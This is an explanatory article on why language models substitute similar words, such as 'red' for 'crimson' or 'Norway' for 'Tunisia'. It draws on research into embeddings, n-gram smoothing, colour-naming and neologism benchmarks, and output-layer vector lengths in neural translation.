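# Hallucination by similar-word substitution: why a language model says "red" for "crimson"

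## The crimson and red example and what counts as a substitution

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as does much of today's machine translation. Sometimes a model makes a similar-word substitution, which means it uses a similar word, name or concept, such as a neighbouring colour or a different country, in place of the one that the text called for or the user asked about. The result usually reads well because the replacement fits the sentence about as smoothly as the original would have. When the result is also false, or the source text does not support it, the error is a kind of hallucination.

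Suppose "red" appears millions of times in a model's training data and "crimson" only a handful of times. Both words describe dresses, sunsets and embarrassed faces. The model therefore has plenty of evidence that the two words are used alike, but almost none that crimson is specifically a deep red leaning toward purple. As a result, it writes "red" in a sentence that calls for "crimson".

The crimson and red example is hypothetical and illustrates how an undertrained model could replace a word with a similar one. Current chatbots define "crimson" correctly, use it in stories and can give its color code for web pages. Real systems have made the same kind of error, though. An early neural translation system, for example, translated "Tunisia" as "Norway".

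### How a model gets from text to a word

A language model works on tokens, each of which is a whole word or a piece of one. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into these tokens. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal as a set of tokens that can combine into any text the model might need to produce. Short tokens can form a wider range of texts than long ones, but each text needs more of them, so designers use a mixture. A word as common as "red" normally has its own token. Depending on the tokeniser, "crimson" may also have its own token, or it may be split into pieces such as "crim" and "son".

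The model then converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. An embedding has 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's older GPT-3, according to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of*. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the model's predictions of the next token, and tokens that people use in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. In the article's example, the sentence "I hired a pet sitter to feed my" may well continue with "dog" or "cat" but hardly ever with "chair", so the embedding for "dog" is closer to the one for "cat" than to the one for "chair".

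The underlying idea is the distributional hypothesis, which the linguist Zellig Harris put forward in 1954: words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Zimmerman and colleagues mention a distinction within it between words that occur next to each other, like "crimson" and "robe", and words that have the same neighbours, like "crimson" and "red". Sharing neighbours makes one word a candidate to replace another.

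A language model can substitute "red" for "crimson" without ever having seen a colour, at least if it was trained only on text. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, tested whether six fairly small open models arrange colour descriptions the way people perceive colours. At each layer (each successive stage of the model's computation), they compared the similarities between descriptions with distances in CIELAB, a standard map of perceived colour. On a scale where 1 would mean the same pattern, the match ranged from about 0 to 0.2. It was best in the early to middle layers and weakened toward the output, where the model picks its next token. Colour descriptions in different languages matched each other better, at 0.15 to 0.7. The models did contain colour information, since simple classifiers using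 the best-matching layers reached 96.7% accuracy on a colour classification task. But models of this sort seem to represent "crimson" and "red" similarly mostly because people write about the two in the same way.

The last step is choosing a token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the text so far is "The cardinal wore a robe of deep", and that "red" has a probability of 0.40 and "crim" has 0.32 (the figures are invented). If "son" follows "crim" with probability 0.95, then "crimson" has a probability of 0.32 × 0.95, or about 0.30. A program that always takes the most probable token will write "red" every time, even though "crimson" is only somewhat less probable. A program that draws tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, will write "crimson" about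 three times in ten. The same model can therefore appear to lack the word "crimson" or to have it, depending on how the program is set to choose tokens.

### When a similar word is an error

The University of Hong Kong's business school divides hallucinations into factual hallucinations, which conflict with the real world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the text or instructions the user supplied. A substitution can be either or both. A model can also make substitutions without having been trained on bad text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper hosted by OpenAI, argues that training objectives would lead to some errors even if every sentence in the training data were true.

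Whether a substitution is an error depends on how the two words are related, and the fact that they appear in similar contexts is a poor guide to that. Replacing "dog" with "cat" changes the facts, while replacing "sofa" with "couch" does not, even though the words in each pair have similar embeddings. Translators have long had to sort such cases. In 2018, the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group of the web-standards body W3C published a draft catalogue of more than a hundred kinds of translation problem, and several of its categories also fit substitutions by language models well.

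Synonyms are the easy case. A model that writes "couch" for "sofa" has made no mistake unless someone specified the wording in advance. The W3C catalogue gives the example of a French text that keeps the word "e-mail" although the client's guidelines required "courriel". Readers understand it, but it still counts as a terminology error. Contracts and technical manuals contain many words that must not be replaced with synonyms.

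Writing "red" for "crimson" replaces a word with a broader one. A crimson robe is also red, so the new sentence is still true but less informative. Translators call this under-translation, and the catalogue's example is a word for a particular type of military officer translated as a word for officers in general. Sometimes this is not an error, because the target language has no closer word. The reverse is over-translation. A model that writes "crimson" where its source has only "red" adds a detail the source doesn't contain. If the robe happens to be crimson, the sentence is true but still unfaithful to the source.

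That rule holds for plain positive statements but reverses under negation. "The robe is not crimson" does not imply "the robe is not red", since the robe could be scarlet. Replacing "crimson" with "red" here produces a claim that the source does not support, while replacing "red" with "crimson" would be safe. The rule also reverses after words like "every". A shop that promises to discount every crimson coat has not promised to discount every red one. So a broader term is a mild error in most descriptions but can be a serious one in a rule, a warning or a contract.

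Norway and Tunisia are sibling terms, meaning different members of the same class. Nothing can be both countries, so a sentence about one is generally false when it names the other, and the catalogue would classify the swap as plain mistranslation. Replacing "crimson" with "scarlet" also swaps siblings, but the border between the two shades is vague, and a reader who only needs to know that the robe is some kind of red is not misled. The harm from swapping siblings depends on how much they have in common and whether the reader cares about the differences.

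In the last kind of substitution, the model swaps words with similar spellings. "Cerise" and "cerulean" begin with the same three letters, but cerise is a pinkish red and cerulean is a blue. Similar spellings cause the most trouble in the names of people, medicines and software, where only a few letters may separate two unrelated things. Some pairs fit two categories, such as Slovakia and Slovenia, which are both look-alikes and siblings.

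All of these get worse when the user has no way to notice. A model that writes "I have little on crimson, but red dyes were made as follows" tells the user that it has changed the subject. If it gives the same facts under the heading "crimson", the substitution is silent, and only a reader who already knows the answer will notice it.

### Four things that "lacking a word" can mean

Saying that a model writes "red" because it "lacks" the word "crimson" can mean several things, which have different remedies.

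Taken literally, it means that the model has no way to write the word. Older translation systems that worked from a fixed list of whole words could not write any word outside the list. Current tokenisers rarely have this problem, because they can spell an unlisted word out of smaller pieces, down to single characters or the bytes that encode them. But a model that can spell a word may still handle it badly. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that phrases containing unlikely pairs of tokens were unusually prone to hallucination. When they split the same phrases into different tokens, the rate fell by 90% in Llama 3.1, which suggests that the tokens were the cause.

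A word may also have a good token that rarely appeared in training, as in the crimson example. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment on this problem. Networks much simpler than a language model learned to name colour patches from about 12,400 one-word descriptions that people had given in a guessing game. A colour word occurred 328 times on average, and the most common occurred 2,585 times. The trained networks used an average of 13.6 different colour words, against 49 in the human data. When the researchers copied the examples of rare words until each had 100, the networks' vocabulary rose to 28.6 words. With 200 examples each, it rose to 35.9.

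Throughout, a partner network picked the right patch 86 or 87% of the time, even when most of the vocabulary was lost. This suggests that a model can drop its rarer words without penalty if the test measures only whether the message got through. A further round of training, in which the networks played the game and learned from winning, brought the vocabulary to 31.8 words even without the copied examples, but the words drifted much further from what people mean by them. Zhang and colleagues' results show that rarity alone can push a word out of use and that more examples bring it back. Their networks chose from a fixed list of labels, so the results don't measure how often a chatbot would drop rare words.

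A model can also lack knowledge of the thing itself. Suppose a paint company launches a shade named "Harbour Ember" a month after a model's training ends. The model can easily write the name because both words are common, but it has no information about the paint. If it describes the shade anyway, it has to work from names that seem similar, and it may well describe an orange-red that belongs to another product. The name is correct, but the description is a substitution. More training on the words "harbour" and "ember" would not help, because the model must either have facts about the paint or decline to describe it.

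Finally, the model may have learned both the word and what it refers to, and still write a more common word. People write "red" far more often than "crimson", even about crimson objects, and a program trained to predict what people write will tend to do the same. To tell this apart from ignorance, one can ask the model what crimson is. If it explains correctly and then calls a crimson robe "red" in its own description, it had the knowledge but used the more common word. Of the four meanings, this one best fits current models and ordinary colour words, and researchers have some measurements of it.

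### What colour-naming studies have counted

To count directly how often a model says "red" for "crimson", a study would need cases where "crimson" is the right answer, such as colour patches that most people call crimson, and would have to let the model choose its own words. The recent studies of colour naming each fail to meet at least one of these conditions. They use vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text.

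The closest study is *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025). It showed 957 plain colour patches to six open models, all small by current standards, and asked "What would you call this color?" a hundred times for each patch. Twenty-one words that all the models shared made up 67.7% of the answers. The list includes "red", "maroon", "coral" and "magenta", but not "crimson". Two models, GLM4.1V and MiniCPM, used words from the list for more than 88% of their answers, and GLM4.1V called a wide range of different blues simply "blue". Qwen2.5 and JanusPro went outside the list about half the time. When the more varied models did so, they mostly added a modifier to a basic word, as in "dark red", which restores some of the detail lost by the broader term, rather than using a separate word like "crimson".

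These percentages don't show how many of the "red" answers replaced a more exact name. The instructions asked for a simple colour name and everyday language, so a person who followed them might also say "red". Gomez-Villa and colleagues also did not compare the models' answers with the name that people give each patch.

In a more informative side experiment, the same 957 colours appeared on computer-rendered objects, including a mug, a sofa and a teddy bear. Qwen2.5 used the shared words in 55% of its answers about plain patches and 90% of its answers about objects. InternVL3 used modifiers in about 54% of its answers about sofas and 6.4% of those about cubes. Shading on a rendered object alters the image somewhat, which may explain part of the difference. But the models had the same vocabulary in both conditions, and a change of subject was enough to make them stop using much of it. This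 suggests that they had learned the rarer words but favoured more common ones.

The problem does not steadily decrease as models get larger. The researchers also compared versions of InternVL that have the same image-processing part but different language models. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), drew 73% of its answers from the shared words. The version with 8 billion parameters drew 60% of its answers from them, and the version with 14 billion drew 79%.

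Tests on a larger set of models restrict the answers. *ColorBench* (2025) covers 32 vision-language models, most of which scored above 60% on recognising colours, but its questions are multiple-choice, so the models never have to produce a word themselves. *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (Yue, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leading models of April 2026. It allowed only eleven basic colour words, so the best possible answer for a crimson patch was "red".

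The models did surprisingly badly even with that short list to choose from. Under standard daylight, each matched the reference name on at most three of the eight patches, and nearly all of them got yellow, purple and brown wrong. One small Qwen model answered "brown" to almost every warm-toned patch. The reference names may explain some of the mismatches, since Yue and colleagues assigned them by formula without asking any people, and eight patches is a very small sample. If the mismatches are real, the models are substituting one basic colour for another, which is a worse error than "red" for "crimson". The test cannot distinguish a model that misjudges the colour from one that judges it correctly but picks the wrong word.

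## How a model learns about rare words from similar ones

If a model has learned a lot about "red" and little about "crimson", treating "crimson" as a kind of "red" is usually a good guess. Language models often need guesses like this because even an enormous training text contains only a small fraction of the word sequences people will write.

### Why counting is not enough

The simplest way to predict the next word is to count which words followed the current one in the training text. If "crimson" occurs 200 times and "dress" follows it three times, the estimated probability of "dress" after "crimson" is 3/200, or 0.015. If "gown" never follows "crimson", its estimated probability is zero, and a model built on these counts treats "crimson gown" as impossible.

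*Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) estimated how often such a model would be wrong. (An n-gram is a sequence of n words.) The paper used about 366 million words of English text, containing some 260,000 different words. Those words could form 68 billion different pairs, but only 14.5 million occurred, 8 million of them just once. To estimate what share of the sequences in new text would be new, the paper used a formula that goes back to Alan Turing, which divides the number of sequences that occurred exactly once by the length of the text. For three-word sequences, that is 53.7 million divided by 365.9 million, or 14.7%. For pairs, it is 2.2%.

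The longer a sequence of words is, the more likely it is to be missing from the training data. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) compared Wikipedia articles with the roughly 100 million words of other articles used to train several models. In the new articles, 6% of word pairs, 31% of three-word sequences and most five-word sequences did not appear in the training data. Far larger training sets have mainly increased coverage of short sequences. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) compared text generated by two families of open models, OLMo and Pythia, with their training data. Nearly all sequences shorter than four words had occurred in training, but almost none longer than six had. A prompt of ordinary length is therefore new as a whole, and many sensible word pairs containing a rare word like "crimson" will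 also be missing from the training data.

When a word pair was missing from the training data, early systems fell back on how common the second word was in general. *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities* (Dagan, Lee and Pereira, 1999) gives the example of a speech recogniser choosing between "eat a peach" and "eat a beach". If neither phrase occurs in training and "beach" is the more common noun, the fallback favours "eat a beach" because it ignores the connection between "eat" and the noun that follows.

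### Borrowing from classes and neighbours

The distributional hypothesis offers a better fallback. Prediction needs only a weaker version of it, which is that two words that have shared many neighbours so far will probably share others too. Researchers still dispute how far such patterns amount to meaning. Zimmerman and colleagues note that nobody knows how much of their language people learn this way, or which patterns matter most. But they argue that the patterns must be enough for fairly human-like use of language, since a text-only model receives only sequences of symbols.

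Brown and colleagues applied the idea by sorting their vocabulary into 1,000 classes and predicting each word in two steps:

P(word | preceding words) = P(its class | classes of the preceding words) × P(word | its class)

If "red", "scarlet" and "crimson" share a class, the first factor is the chance that a colour word comes next, which every colour word in the training text helps to estimate. The second factor is how often a word from that class is "crimson".

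A program built the classes using only counts of adjacent words. It gave each of the 1,000 most common words its own class and then added the remaining words one at a time. After each addition, it merged the two classes whose merger lost the least information about which class tends to follow which. It put the days of the week in one class and "water", "gas", "coal" and "acid" in another. A third held "that" and the typing errors "tha" and "theat". Other classes made little sense, such as one with both "Minister" and "mover".

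Replacing words with classes cut the expected share of new three-part sequences from 14.7% to 3.8%, but it made the predictions worse. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between on average, so lower is better. On a separate million-word sample, perplexity was 244 for the word model, 271 for the class model and 236 for a mixture of the two. The mixture did best because classes improve predictions where word counts are thin but worsen them when they replace good counts.

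A class model distinguishes words of the same class only by how common they are overall. Brown and colleagues point out that "Thursday" and "Friday" appear near very similar words, yet people rarely say "Thank God it's Thursday" or worry about Thursday the 13th.

Dagan and colleagues did away with fixed classes and gave each word its own list of similar words. To estimate the chance of a second word w₂ after a first word w₁, their method averages over the similar words s:

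P(w₂ | w₁) = Σ weight(s) × P(w₂ | s), where the weights add up to 1

The weights depend on how closely the words that follow s match those that follow w₁. The researchers measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and made the weight proportional to 10^(−4D). If one neighbour's D is 0.5 higher than another's, its weight is a hundred times smaller. Their best version used up to 60 neighbours per word, also took some account of the second word's overall frequency, and applied only to pairs that had never occurred in training.

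The similarity-based model was trained on 40.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. On word pairs missing from the training text, its perplexity was 20% lower than the old fallback method's. Only about a tenth of the test pairs were missing, so overall perplexity fell only slightly, from 237.4 to 231.7. In a speech recognition test, the two methods gave different answers for 96 words where one of them was right, and the similarity method was right on 64 of these. A second experiment tested whether methods could pick which of two equally common verbs was more likely to take a given noun as its object. Methods based on similarity did far better than the old fallback, which did no better than guessing. They also did better than averaging over other nouns with random weights, so the gain came from choosing similar words.

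### "Crimson dress" and "crimson tape"

Suppose that neither "dress" nor "tape" ever follows "crimson" in the training text, and that the method's average gives "red" a weight of 0.7 and "scarlet" a weight of 0.3.

| Next word | After "red" | After "scarlet" | Estimate after "crimson" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dress | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.7 × 0.010 + 0.3 × 0.020 = 0.013 |
| tape | 0.004 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.004 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.0028 |

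The estimate for "crimson dress" is useful because the phrase makes sense and a model that relied on counts would have ruled it out. But "tape" follows "red" mostly because "red tape" is an idiom for bureaucracy, and the idiom doesn't carry over to other shades, so the estimate for "crimson tape" is wrong. Both estimates come from the same calculation, which gives no sign that the second is a mistake.

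More examples of "crimson" would reveal the difference. If "tape" really followed it with probability 0.0028, then 10,000 occurrences of "crimson" should include about 28 of "crimson tape". Finding none would be strong evidence against the estimate. With only five occurrences, "crimson tape" would be absent 99% of the time even if the estimate were right, but "crimson dress" would also be absent 94% of the time. Five occurrences are therefore too few to distinguish a phrase that people avoid from one that just hasn't appeared in the training data yet.

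The method that Dagan and colleagues used also replaces good guesses sooner than bad ones. Once "crimson dress" appears in the training text, the method uses its count instead of an estimate based on similar words. "Crimson tape" never appears, so it keeps its estimated probability. The error shrinks as "crimson" becomes more common, because the method then sets aside less probability for missing pairs.

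### From lists of neighbours to embeddings

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, replaced the list of neighbours with embeddings, which they called feature vectors. Their network looks up the embedding of each of the last few words, joins these into one long list of numbers, x, and computes a score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary:

y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

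Here b, d, W, U and H are numbers that training adjusts together with the embeddings, and tanh is a smooth S-shaped function. Because the whole calculation is smooth, a small change in an embedding makes only a small change in the scores. So if a rare word such as "crimson" has nearly the same embedding as "red", the network makes nearly the same predictions after either word.

The benefit multiplies when several words in a sentence have similar counterparts. In the paper's example, a network trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should also assign a higher probability to "A dog was running in a room", although almost every word is different. This is because "cat" is similar to "dog", "walking" to "running", and "bedroom" to "room". One training sentence thus helps the network predict many sentences that were not in its training data.

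On a collection of about 1.2 million words, the best network, averaged with a model based on three-word counts, had a perplexity of 252. The best count-based rival, which used Brown's classes, had 312. On a larger collection of news stories, with 14 million words for training, the gap was smaller, at 109 against 117. We would expect a smaller gap if similarity helps most when data is scarce, but the comparison doesn't prove this, because the two collections also differed in other ways and the researchers stopped training on the larger one after three weeks on 40 processors.

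These results provide little evidence about individual rare words. In the smaller collection, Bengio and colleagues merged all words that occurred three times or fewer into a single symbol, which removed about two-thirds of the vocabulary. If "crimson" had occurred three times, the network would have treated it the same as every other merged word.

They did propose a way to add a new word later to a variant of the network. The word's first embedding would be a weighted average of the embeddings of the words the network predicted in its place. Suppose "crimson" is new and appears after "She wore a robe of deep", where the network gave "red" a probability of 0.5, "purple" 0.3 and "blue" 0.2. The embedding of "red" would then get half the weight in the average. This is the same averaging as in the dress example, applied to embeddings.

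### Why a rare word's embedding is less certain

A network learns that "red" and "crimson" are similar without being told. The embeddings start as random numbers. Each time the network reads a word and predicts the next, training slightly shifts the embedding of the word it read in the direction that would have made the correct next word more probable. "Dress", "velvet" and "sunset" follow both "red" and "crimson", so over many sentences training pushes the two embeddings in similar directions. Current models have many more layers, but training adjusts their embeddings in much the same way.

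In the network that Bengio and colleagues built, learning from a prediction changes only the embeddings of the words the network has just read. Because "crimson" is rare, it might get only a handful of adjustments while "red" gets millions. With so few, its embedding still depends partly on its random starting point and partly on which sentences happened to contain it. If four out of five of those sentences were from reports on Harvard's sports teams, which are known as the Crimson, the embedding might end up closer to "varsity" than to "red".

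Similarity based on counts is just as fragile. Dagan and colleagues listed the nouns most similar to "guy", judging by the verbs that took them as objects. By one measure, the list began with "kid", "lot", "thing", "man", "doctor" and "girl". When they dropped every noun–verb pair that had occurred only once, which was 14% of the data, "kid", "lot" and "thing" stayed at the top, but the next four nouns were "reason", "break", "ball" and "answer". "Guy" was among the thousand most common nouns in 44 million words of news, so lists for rare words are presumably even less stable.

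To confuse "crimson" with "red", a model probably needs enough examples to place "crimson" among the colours but too few to separate it from "red", the most common word near it. If a word occurred only once or twice, its embedding is uncertain and may not be close to that of "red" or any other related word.

A well-chosen embedding can change a model's behavior a lot, even when the rest of the model stays the same. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes an experiment in which John Hewitt, Oyvind Tafjord, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim added a made-up word to Google's small open model Gemma-3-4B and trained only the word's embedding, on examples of very short answers. They then asked the model for synonyms of the new word. One of its suggestions, "lack", also produced a short answer, though it had looked like a mistake. When they requested "a lack answer" to a question about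 tiramisu, the recipe was little more than a list: mascarpone, coffee, ladyfingers, repeat.

The model learned only a single list of numbers for its new word, but it could use the word in a question and relate it to existing words. The new word also had a neighbour that no thesaurus would list as related. The researchers picked out this one case because it surprised them, so it doesn't show how often such neighbours occur.

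### How well current models handle new words

Newly coined words are a good test because they appear rarely or never in a model's training data. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 recent Korean words and expressions, dated each one, and tested 21 models on them. Commercial models correctly defined an average of 34.7% of the words that had appeared before their training data ended, and 11.1% of those that appeared later. Models with downloadable weights averaged 11.1% and 1.1%.

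Models did not always know words that existed before their training ended. Five models that Kim and colleagues examined year by year could define only 13 to 30% of the words from the final year of their training data, which had had little time to spread. *KoNeoBench* (2026), another Korean test, also suggests that rarity matters. Average scores on most of its tasks were around 30 to 50 out of 100, although most of the models came out after many of the words had appeared.

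A model can work out some new words from their parts, so a correct definition doesn't always mean that it saw the word in training. Commercial models defined 37% of institutional terms from the word alone, and most of those terms are strings of familiar nouns. The models defined only 27% of colloquial words, half of which are blends and abbreviations. One such word, for a sudden awkward silence, keeps a single syllable from each of three longer words, so a model has little from which to infer its meaning.

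Models define words much better when they also get a sentence that uses the word. For words that appeared after training ended, the commercial models' average rose from 11.1% to 31.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 19.5% to 41.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 from 11.2% to 41.8%. The models were much better at choosing a sentence's missing word from four options than at defining words, and the commercial models chose correctly 83.3% of the time for these newest words. They did about as well on words they couldn't define, so picking the right word for a sentence is weak evidence that a model knows what the word means.

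Kim and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so their figures measure how often models lack a definition but not how often they make one up. Another model graded the answers and agreed with a human grader 81% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

Results for Chinese were similar. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 recent expressions. The best, Kimi-K2.5, defined 67.7% of them correctly, and GPT-5.1 defined 50.9%. Three of the strongest models failed on the same 1,058 expressions. When the researchers added one example sentence, each of the three defined 37 to 50% of these correctly, and with three sentences, 53 to 67%. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because a language model wrote the example sentences using the definitions, whereas the Korean sentences came from real texts.

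Models can also follow new words or rules from a description alone. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages to several models without giving examples of correct output. They designed the rules to conflict with familiar patterns, so a model that merely continued those patterns would get them wrong. They collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five set-ups: GPT-4o, Qwen with and without step-by-step reasoning, OLMo and Llama. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and a few translations matched the answer key exactly. Familiar patterns still strongly influenced the output, though the leading models of 2026, which were not tested, may be less affected.

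The Chinese test includes a case where a model gave a similar word even though it could explain the new one. Chinese internet users often disguise a phrase by writing it with different characters that sound similar. Zhao and colleagues asked models to explain such expressions and, separately, to restore the original wording. Kimi-K2.5 correctly explained one that stands for "to have lost one's wits", but when asked for the original wording, it gave a similar word that means "dementia". It failed to restore 27.9% of the sound-alike expressions that it could explain. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed on 24.2% and Gemma3-27B on 54.1%. The most common error was to write a paraphrase or synonym instead of the exact phrase.

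## How the last layer of a model favours a similar word

A model treats "red" and "crimson" alike when it reads them because their embeddings are similar. When it generates text, however, only one of them can come next. The model's last layer scores every token in the vocabulary against the text so far, and "red" can score higher even if "crimson" fits the sentence better.

### From vectors to probabilities

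The earlier layers condense the text so far into a single list of numbers, the internal vector. Every token has an output vector of the same length. Some models reuse a token's embedding as its output vector, while others learn a separate one. To compute a token's logit, the model multiplies the internal vector by the token's output vector, number by number, and adds up the results. Some models then add the token's bias, a number that is the same in every context.

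It helps to picture each list as an arrow with a length and a direction. The calculation then becomes:

logit = length of internal vector × length of output vector × cosine of the angle between them + bias

The cosine is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It measures how well the token fits the context. To get probabilities, the model raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, which is called softmax. Only the differences between logits matter, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) gives the same last step, without the bias, for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

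Here is an invented example. The internal vector has length 10, there are no biases, and the context calls for "crimson".

| Word | Cosine | Length of output vector | Logit | Share of the pair's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crimson | 0.90 | 1.0 | 10 × 1.0 × 0.90 = 9.0 | 23% |
| red | 0.85 | 1.2 | 10 × 1.2 × 0.85 = 10.2 | 77% |

The output vector for "crimson" is closer in direction to the internal vector, but "red" gets the higher logit because its output vector is longer. If both output vectors had length 1.0, the logits would be 9.0 for "crimson" and 8.5 for "red", and "crimson" would have a probability of about 62%. With the lengths in the table and a cosine of 0.90 for "crimson", the cosine for "red" has to fall below 0.75 before "crimson" gets the higher logit. The internal vector must therefore align closely with "crimson" and clearly less with "red", which is hard to learn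 from a few examples.

The length of the internal vector also affects the probabilities, because it multiplies every score. At length 5, "red" would take about 65% of the pair's probability, and at length 20 about 92%. A longer vector gives the higher-scoring word a larger share, but it can't change which word scores higher unless the layer also adds biases.

A high bias would also help a common word, but it adds the same amount to the word's score in every context, even in a sentence about tax law where no colour belongs. Extra length multiplies the cosine, so it adds nothing when the word is at right angles to the context and lowers the score when the cosine is negative. It helps most where the word nearly fits. For "red", those are largely contexts where people might also write "crimson", "scarlet" or "ruby".

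### Why common words tend to have longer vectors

Each time the model predicts a token in training, the last layer's output vectors all shift a little. If the model gave a token probability p, the shift is proportional to:

- (1 − p) × internal vector, if that token was the correct one
- −p × internal vector, if another token was correct

Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 0.4 during training. If the next word is "red", the output vector for "red" moves toward the internal vector with a strength of 0.6. If the next word is "crimson", the output vector for "red" moves away with a strength of 0.4. Contexts that call for a colour word tend to produce internal vectors with similar directions, so the many updates toward them move the output vector for "red" in roughly the same direction and can make it long. The output vector for "crimson" gets few of these updates, and it moves slightly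 away whenever the text has a different colour.

Some of this advantage is justified, since people write "red" far more often than "crimson". It becomes a problem if it is bigger than the real difference in frequency, or if the task calls for a particular word, however rare. Translation is such a task, and much of the early evidence comes from it.

### Tunisia, Norway and a dictionary

*Incorporating Discrete Translation Lexicons into Neural Machine Translation* (Arthur, Neubig and Nakamura, 2016) describes a neural system that translated "I come from Tunisia" into a Japanese sentence meaning "I'm from Norway". The paper traces errors like this to the use of vectors. Vectors let a network share what it learns between similar words, but they also let it pick a word that fits the sentence and doesn't match the source. Older phrase-based systems rarely made such errors because they chose from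 a stored table of word and phrase pairs, and a single example in the training text could be enough to add a pair.

The remedy was to give the neural network a table as well. As the network writes each word, it assigns attention weights to the source words, which show how much it is drawing on each one. The researchers used these weights to look up how probable each Japanese word was as a translation, and then added a term to its logit:

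new logit = old logit + ln(dictionary probability + 0.001)

Suppose the dictionary gives the Japanese word for Tunisia a probability of 0.9 and the word for Norway a probability of 0. The two terms are about −0.1 and −6.9, and the difference between them multiplies the odds of "Tunisia" over "Norway" by 901. "Tunisia" is therefore the more likely output unless the network's original odds favoured "Norway" by more than 901 to 1. The constant of 0.001 keeps words outside the dictionary possible.

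With the dictionary, the system translated the Tunisia sentence correctly. It also corrected a sentence in which "fragile things" had become "valuables", and a question about extramarital affairs that the plain network had turned into one about soccer. "Soccer" is hardly similar in meaning to "extramarital affairs", but it is likely to follow "Do you have an opinion about". A model can therefore choose a wrong word because it fits the rest of the sentence, even if it is not very similar to the right one.

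On Wikipedia articles about Kyoto, the dictionary raised the system's BLEU score from 20.9 to 23.2. (BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one, on a scale of 0 to 100.) On travel conversations, the score rose from 48.3 to 49.7. Arthur and his co-workers also checked words that occurred fewer than eight times in the data. With the dictionary, the system recovered 50% of these words on the travel conversations, up from 17%, but only 19.3% on the Kyoto articles, up from 17.7%. The travel test had 508 short sentences, so the larger jump probably comes from a small number of words.

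A program built this dictionary from the same sentence pairs that trained the network, so the training text already contained the evidence for the right translations, and the network had not fully used it. A published English–Japanese dictionary with 104,000 entries helped less when the researchers added it in the same way. It covered less than 10% of the different English words in the Kyoto collection, and the BLEU score there did not improve.

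### Fauci and Chan

A year later, Nguyen and Chiang (2017) examined the last layer in *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation*. Given an Uzbek sentence that ends "says American scientist Anthony Fauci", their system wrote "says James Chan". Fauci was then a well-known American immunologist, and Margaret Chan had been head of the World Health Organization. Their surnames appeared in similar contexts in the training text, as did the surname of Edward Jenner, the pioneer of the smallpox vaccine. But "Chan" was more common than "Fauci", and "James" was more common than "Anthony" or "Margaret".

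The researchers broke down the scores at the point where the surname should have appeared. The internal vector had length 19.5.

| Name | Length of output vector | Cosine | Bias | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan | 5.25 | 0.144 | −1.53 | 13.2 |
| Fauci | 4.69 | 0.154 | −1.35 | 12.8 |
| Jenner | 5.23 | 0.120 | −1.59 | 10.7 |

"Fauci" had the highest cosine and the highest bias but lost because its vector was shorter. If all three names had vectors of length 5 and nothing else changed, "Fauci" would score about 13.7 and "Chan" about 12.5.

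Output vectors were generally longer for more common words, except among the most common ones. The biases followed the opposite pattern, so in this system they tended to favour rare words, as with "Fauci", but not by enough to make up for the difference in vector length.

Nguyen and Chiang then trained systems in which all output vectors and the internal vector had the same fixed length, usually 5, so that only the angle and the bias could separate two words. Fixing the lengths raised BLEU by 1.0 to 3.8 points on eight of nine data sets, and the change on the ninth was too small to distinguish from chance. It also corrected a similar-word substitution in the translation of a Turkish sentence about an aid conference in Kenya. One ordinary system had placed the conference in Myanmar, and another had called it "Afghan".

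In the Turkish experiments, a vector length of 5 gave a BLEU score of 16.1 on development data, compared with 13.6 for a length of 3 and 14.4 for a length of 7. Short vectors limit how far apart two logits can be, so the network could not fit even its training text well. With the longest vectors, it fitted the training text best but translated new sentences less well than with a length of 5.

Fixing the lengths did not correct the translation of Fauci's name. The new system replaced both of his names with a marker for unknown words, which is better than naming the wrong person but still isn't a translation. The system got the name right only after the researchers also added a small network that predicts the output from the source word, with much less influence from the rest of the sentence. This network works like a dictionary that the system learns along with everything else.

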